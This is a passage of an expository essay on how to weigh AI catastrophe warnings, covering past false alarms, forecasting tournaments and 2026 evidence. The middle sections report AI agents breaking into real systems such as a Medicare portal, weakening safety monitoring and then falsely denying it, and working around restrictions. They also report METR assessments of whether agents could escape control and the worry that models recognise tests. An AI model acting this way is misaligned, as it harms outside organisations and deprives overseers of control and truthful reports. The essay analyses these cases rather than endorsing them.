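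Ehrlich's forecast was wrong even if people averted the famine by acting on such warnings, because he had said it was too late to prevent a large rise in the death rate. Plant breeders had also begun their work long before his book came out. The warnings could also have done great harm. William and Paul Paddock's *Famine 1975!* (1967) argued that America should give no food aid to countries it couldn't save, and put India among them. If governments had followed that advice, they might have caused some of the deaths that the book predicted.

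Self-replicating nanomachines are a closer parallel to AI, because the fear rested almost entirely on argument. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If some escaped and kept copying themselves, they might consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy made the idea famous in an essay in 2000. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines couldn't work because nothing could pick up and place single atoms as freely as they would need to. In 2004, Drexler and a colleague wrote that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so nobody would have much reason to build them.

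Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine since 2000, and few people still worry about grey goo. It may still be possible, and it wouldn't count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's criteria, if only because no government acted on the warning. But the episode shows that a clever argument from plausible physics can make a danger seem much closer than it is. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because AI has made substantial progress since 2000 and companies have reasons to build more capable systems.

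Experts still disagree about whether fixing the year 2000 bug was worth the money. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Critics call the spending a waste because countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also had little trouble. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Both sides could be partly right, since engineers found and fixed serious faults and some organisations probably spent far too much.

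### What failed alarms should cost

People may be tempted to ignore a warning about a new AI system if earlier systems drew warnings and proved harmless. In 2019, for example, OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse. It released the full system nine months later, and no great harm followed.

Scott Alexander answers this reasoning in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. In Alexander's view, the doctor never made a failed prediction, because "this might be the dangerous dose" was reasonable each time. He says the same of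 people who worried about AI systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that the example assumes what is in dispute, because we know that any drug is poisonous at some dose but don't know that AI becomes deadly at some size. One reader asked after how many harmless doses the doctor should admit to being wrong.

Another reader's example gives a way to work this out. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely, and 1% sure that it never will. If 500 days pass without it, your credence that it will happen falls only to 98%. After 990 days it is

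(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 50%

So a long run of harmless days should hardly change your mind at first but should change it a lot near the end. Meanwhile, the chance that the disaster happens on a given day, if it hasn't happened already, rises from about 0.1% on the first day to about 5% on day 991, because few days remain on which it could happen. People can become less sure that a disaster will ever come and still have more reason to worry about tomorrow.

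Nobody knows how long AI would have to develop without a catastrophe to cast doubt on the warnings, or whether to measure that period in years, computation or capabilities. Someone who believes the warnings can therefore keep extending it. To avoid this, people who warn about AI could say in advance how far systems would have to advance without trouble before they lowered their estimate of the risk, and by how much they would lower it.

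The cost to the warner's credibility depends on how strongly they put the warning. Suppose you think it equally likely that a critic's estimates are accurate and that all the systems the critic warns about are harmless. The critic says that each of five systems has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and none does. If the estimates were accurate, the chance of five harmless results would have been 0.9⁵, or 59%. Your credence in the critic should fall from 50% to

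0.59 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 37%

If the critic had given each system a 90% chance of disaster, the chance of the same record would have been 0.1⁵, and your credence should fall to about one in 100,000. Alexander is right about cautious warnings, but even those should reduce the warner's credibility a little when no disaster follows. People also tend to remember a 10% warning as a definite prediction. Mazur notes that regulators who act on a false alarm lose credibility, which makes it harder to deal with the next danger.

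A reader offered another reason to find past alarms reassuring. Each new system gives people practice in dealing with misuse, which may prepare them for the next, and many well-behaved AI systems might stop a slightly stronger one that misbehaved. This could be true if abilities grow in small steps and the older systems are trustworthy, but neither safeguard would help much if one system were far ahead of the others.

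### What the record leaves out

Any list of past warnings depends on what people remember. We remember Szilard because his idea worked, and Rutherford's remark because it sounds foolish now. Many physicists must have dismissed ideas that really were nonsense, but nobody writes histories of those dismissals. People have also forgotten many false prophets. We can't tell which group is larger, so famous examples can't show how often dismissal is right.

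The answer also depends on how one words the warning. Soddy's storehouse of explosives did contain the material for atomic bombs, so his warning was true if it meant that atoms held terrible weapons. If it meant that an experiment might destroy the planet, it looks like a false alarm, and Millikan, who mocked the idea of someone blowing up the globe, was correct on that point.

A warning may look false later because people acted on it. In 1974, scientists warned that CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and the layer has begun to recover. Critics put ozone on lists of false alarms, and someone who noticed only that the disaster didn't happen might agree with them. But it would be too easy to excuse every failed forecast by saying that a precaution averted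 the disaster. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to offer evidence like that for CFCs, where researchers could measure the damage and show how the agreement reduced it.

Extinction is missing from the record for a different reason. Only survivors can look back on the past, however dangerous it was. Imagine 1,000 planets where a new technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone and 1,000 where it has a 50% chance. About 990 of the safer planets and 500 of the more dangerous ones would still have inhabitants. Historians on all of these inhabited planets could truthfully write that no technology had ever killed everyone.

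Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think the survivors should consider it about twice as likely that they live on a safer planet, since about twice as many of those are left. Others think they should conclude nothing, because they could never have observed their own extinction. Either way, they can't treat a clean record as proof that the technology was safe. They would learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival, such as close calls, smaller accidents or, for colliders, the survival of distant stars.

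Scott Alexander raises a related problem with citing technology's good record. In an Astral Codex Ten post about the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's case for being less hostile to AI, he agrees that new technology has been a great bet overall, but adds that nobody should stake everything they have even on a great bet. Suppose a society tries ten inventions, each with an even chance of going badly. If a bad result means an accident at a power station, the society can lose about five times and still come out well ahead. If a bad result means extinction, its chance of surviving all ten is

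(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

A 50% chance of extinction is far higher than most people would assign to any real invention, including AI. If the chance were 1% each time, the society would survive all ten inventions about 90% of the time, and its historians would probably consider the eleventh safe too.

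## What observed AI systems have changed

For a long time, people could only argue about dangerous AI, because no system was capable enough for anyone to test the arguments. The case for worrying rests on three claims: AI systems will match and then surpass the best human researchers, some of them will do harmful things that their developers didn't want, and at least one will then escape human control so completely that people never recover. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the others. By December 2026, researchers had a lot of evidence about capability and some about unwanted behaviour, but nobody had seen a catastrophic loss of control.

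### How capable the systems are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They defined a model's time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The longest horizon was then about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would increase it about tenfold, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

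However, a model with twice the horizon needn't be twice as capable. As Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, nobody has a scale for AI, like Celsius for temperature, on which every step is an equal improvement. Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued against basing policy on estimates of extinction, said he wasn't surprised.

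*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, complete the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages don't measure the share of all research that AI can do.

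In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) says there is less direct evidence that an AI system could design a better successor without human help. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single request and improved the model when asked, but the model was small and not very good. He could give the system only a little computing power, far less than AI companies have. His experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps in building a model on its own, but not that it can find the ideas needed to surpass itself. Anyone who dismisses the danger on the grounds that AI can't do skilled research must now explain these results, though superintelligence remains a forecast.

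### What the systems have done wrong

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A few days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

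Anthropic published cases of its own that month. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a more troubling test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

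A sceptic can treat these as ordinary software failures, which engineers found and fixed, and some of the details support this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other break-ins, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly, so it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of its models' activity, and found no other case as severe.

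Anthropic itself doesn't think a faulty setup is the whole explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company wrote to Congress blaming the setup rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

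People who worry about AI say this is what they predicted. An agent that ignores a restriction in order to finish its work fits, on a small scale, their argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction. But the predictions were fairly loose, and Conitzer isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated some of the recent failures. The agents were also mostly trying too hard to do a job people had given them, which differs from seeking power over the long term.

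How common the behaviour is depends on whether one counts all transcripts or only those that gave the model an opportunity to harm outsiders. There were four cases in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity. In the British test, the model had the opportunity in every run and took it in about a fifth of them. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the institute had removed safeguards and asked the model to hack something.

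Being "caught and corrected" can also take months. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. Such delays are tolerable when the damage is small, but they would matter much more if an agent could use those months to do something irreversible.

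Bayes' rule shows why the same incidents move people by different amounts. Suppose someone gives the whole argument for danger a 10% chance of being right, and thinks incidents like these were 95% likely if it is right. If they also think that complicated software goes wrong so often that the incidents were 60% likely anyway, their credence should rise to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%

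If they had thought the incidents only 5% likely if the sceptical view were true, their credence should rise to about 68%. A sceptic who always expected AI agents to be unreliable should therefore revise their view only a little, and much less than one who used to say that machines simply do as they are told.

### A low risk, for now

No AI system has caused a catastrophe or put itself permanently beyond human control. METR examined how close agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might have been to escaping human control in February and March 2026. It found that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without their developers' permission, but couldn't have made those operations hard to shut down, according to the summary *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). METR didn't examine subtler ways AI might undermine human control, so its findings are only partly reassuring.

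Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the most detailed case that the danger from the company's own models is low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does would be very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment means that a model's aims differ from what its developers intended. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" because of the security incidents.

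In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

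Both sides can quote this review accurately. A rough formula shows why:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, given able) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 0.1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. If the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe rises to 50%, the overall risk rises to 2.5%, even if the other two chances stay the same.

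A sceptic can say that independent experts reviewed the evidence and found a low risk, and someone more worried can reply that the main reason for the low risk is disappearing. The sceptic might still be right about the future if companies make models more trustworthy and strengthen safeguards as abilities grow. But the review gives little support to that hope, because its low rating didn't depend mainly on trustworthiness or safeguards. The reviewers also didn't find that the models were secretly hostile, only that they couldn't rule it out.

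The review is limited as evidence because the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. If friendship biased the reviewers, it probably made them kinder to Anthropic. That is a reason to put less trust in their agreement that the risk was low, but hardly a reason to ignore their criticisms.

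Some of the people most worried about AI don't base their case on how present systems behave. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but he was very worried about later ones. His view is consistent, but it means good behaviour from today's models can reassure him only a little.

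### What each side said beforehand

People who worry about AI have made testable forecasts about capability, and several have revised them in public. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits predictions made in January for 2026 and finds that those about software proved much too conservative within about two months. A larger revision followed in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast Anthropic was advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the result at roughly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

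Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then changed their forecast of when AI will be able to replace all of a company's human researchers. The forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They all now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They were right to respond to evidence, but much now depends on one estimate. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

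Anthropic had also said in advance that self-improving AI might start to become a problem if progress became twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. In August it said that this hadn't happened, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Setting such a threshold at least lets others know when to ask the company for an explanation.

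It is harder to find people who have said in advance what AI behaviour would change their minds. Yann LeCun's belief that countermeasures will keep up with AI implies that serious incidents should become rarer or easier to contain as systems improve. If incidents keep getting worse despite companies' efforts, he ought to become less confident. A worried person ought to become less worried if much more capable agents work for years with real opportunities to do harm and don't take them.

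Good test scores alone won't settle whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It would be more convincing if one team trained a hidden fault into a model and another team reliably found it without being told what to look for.

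In 2015, people who dismissed the danger could fairly say that there was no evidence for it, though this was not a strong argument, because the systems of the time were too limited to show many warning signs. They can no longer say so, because AI agents now do research and have broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. Some insiders have found the trend alarming enough to leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. But no known incident of this kind has grown into a disaster that people couldn't stop. Anyone who predicts human extinction from incidents like the breach of a health portal still has to argue that abilities will keep growing, that the bad behaviour will survive attempts to train it away, and that people will fail at every later chance to intervene.

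## What forecasting exercises found

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and skilled forecasters to spend months debating threats to humanity. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute has since checked some of the short-term predictions, looked for the causes of the disagreement and set up a larger panel to track how opinions change.

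### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people whose predictions on short-range questions had proved unusually accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts, and everyone argued again and revised their individual forecasts.

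The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it rewarded long-range forecasts partly by how well people predicted one another's answers. It also paid for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. The estimates varied a lot within each group too. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

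The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about other dangers, though by a smaller margin. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that the experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%.

Months of discussion brought the two sides no closer, which is odd because two people who are both trying to get the answer right should each treat the other's view as evidence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look harder for evidence that suits them when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried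 everyone else was.

The first finding has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make alarming predictions for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The second is harder to excuse, because participants could earn money by judging other people's opinions correctly. But the theory applies to both sides, since the superforecasters risked no more embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 than the experts did.

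### Who was right about the near future

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI, and on all four it did better than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
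| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for AI reaching Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025.

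Progress in the same kind of language model lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count them as a single surprise than as four independent ones. On that basis, the ratio of the two columns' averages favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now give the experts about 71% of that trust. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

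Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier experiment, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on tests such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to predict scores that were too low.

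Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, though. In a separate exercise covering 2025, the median forecast was basically right on two AI benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

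Over all 38 questions in the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual experts and superforecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Participants were also too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median prediction for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

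Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that anyone who trusted any of the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that subject experts predict less well. The tournament's results give little support to that preference, and on AI the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters.

This still doesn't show that 3% is closer to the truth than 0.38%. A person can foresee rapid progress in AI and still misjudge its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, meaning the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest.

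### What would change their minds

Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, most of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

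Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, such as a population that stayed below one million for that long. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI more seriously.

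Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. They also agreed on more than their headline figures suggest:

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
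| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Severe harm here includes extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. So the sceptics thought AI might well cause such harm, but probably not this century. They expected machines to outperform humans at nearly all mental work by 2100 but then to take centuries to displace people. Some argued that AI would also need physical abilities and that many uncommon tasks would still require humans. Rosenberg and colleagues say this part of the sceptics' view needs more research.

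Most of the sceptics still thought the danger was likely enough to matter. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as they would to a 25% chance. Some of these forecasters would not treat the superforecasters' low numbers as a reason to do nothing.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

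The forecasts of two participants show how much difference the answer would make. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. (Both names are aliases.) If METR found these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which would widen the gap to about 30.3 points. If it didn't, they would go to 0.196% and 19.4%, a gap of 19.2 points. Combining their views on how likely such a finding is gives about 22%, so the expected gap is

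0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The answer would therefore close about one point of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at about 5% of the disagreement. Most of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if no dangerous abilities appeared. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean to find such abilities. Some in the concerned group said it would reassure them slightly, because it would show that testers could catch them in time.

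METR judged in early 2026 that agents might start small operations but couldn't make them hard to shut down. This seems to fall short of what the question requires. The question stays open until the end of 2030.

A low figure like 5% was partly unavoidable, because someone's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% should therefore expect at most a 10% chance of rising to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The study also measured each question separately. Several answers together might close more of the gap, though ten answers probably wouldn't close ten times as much, since many of the questions depend on the same developments.

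For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reached 5% by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their own from 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. This could be loyalty to one's own side, or it could be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something.

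Some popular topics were irrelevant to the median person on both sides, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before using it. Sceptics cared more about demonstrations of harm. Two AI disasters with a large and growing number of deaths would have raised their median estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they thought there was about a 0.2% chance of this happening by 2030.

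The two sides' answers to the specific questions rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many animal species that went extinct after humans arrived. Cowen and Alexander used much the same rival reference classes, and the two sides had not settled which is better after 80 hours of work.

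### The 2026 panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey of the same name that the institute now runs. The panel has 339 experts from universities, industry and elsewhere, and superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Arvind Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with his view that forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful even if forecasts of extinction aren't.

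The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

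Comparing the tournament's 3% with the panel's 10% and 2% doesn't show whether experts have become more or less worried. The 3% was for the death of everyone, whereas the panel's figures include disasters that most people would survive. Tournament participants also forecast the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity, with medians of 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Those medians can't show a change of mind either, because the question didn't specify how fast AI would progress, and the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

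Someone who wants a single figure from the panel has to decide how likely each scenario is. Suppose they give rapid progress a 23% chance and, to keep the sum simple, use the slow figure for everything else:

0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 3.8%

*Introducing LEAP* presented the 23% as the average expert's estimate. A reader objected that this was a poor summary of the answers. A middle scenario would probably carry more risk than the slow one, which would raise the total. Medians also can't strictly be combined in this way, so 3.8% is only a rough guide.

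Given the difference between the scenarios, a forecaster who expected slow progress and now thinks rapid progress is likely should raise their estimate of catastrophe, even if their views on the danger of any given system haven't changed. AI progress has already surprised the panel once. In a survey that began on 20 April, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with an 80% chance of completing tasks that take three hours and six minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts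 had.

Respondents to the May and June survey also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. The superforecasters' doubts about extinction evidently don't come from a general belief that AI is safe. Superforecasters and experts mostly expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into vital systems such as power grids.

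Events can test this forecast much sooner than any forecast about extinction. Both groups thought that if such a disaster happens at all, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Combined with the superforecasters' 70%, that implies about a 35% chance by 2035. Ten years without such a disaster would be weak evidence against their view of AI, and a disaster would be evidence for it, but neither would be strong evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

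### Can a record expose exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasters' records partly because of a calculation. They argue that a forecaster could score very well on ordinary questions and still assign 1% to every event whose true probability is one in a million, without anyone being able to detect the error.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so it overstates any smaller risk. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

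The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is about a hundred million with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

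But in their example, F and G forecast different events, so luck with those events can easily hide a small difference in ability. If F and G forecast the same events, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and that luck cancels out.

We can work out what remains. Write ε for G's minimum of 1%, and p for the true probability of an event rarer than that. F's expected advantage on that event under the log score is

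p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this is about ε/4. Only a fraction ε of all questions are so rare, so the average advantage per question is ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the gap between their scores, which measures how much luck affects it, also comes to about ε²/4 per question. For a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

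N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 108,000

For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, which gives

N = 3 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 81,000

Roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either scoring rule, but 99% of those questions don't help distinguish F from G, because F and G agree on them. If every question has a true probability below 1%, the ε² in each formula becomes ε, and the totals fall to about 1,080 for the log score and 810 for the Brier score. These calculations assume that luck follows a bell curve. But F occasionally loses heavily when something very unlikely happens, which raises the log-score totals to about 140,000 for the full set of questions and 1,400 for those below 1%.

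This is still a lot of forecasts, but G is only a mild exaggerator. The average true probability below 1% is 0.5%, so G typically overstates rare risks by a factor of about two. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Take someone who says 1% about events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were correct, the chance that none of 300 independent events would happen is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

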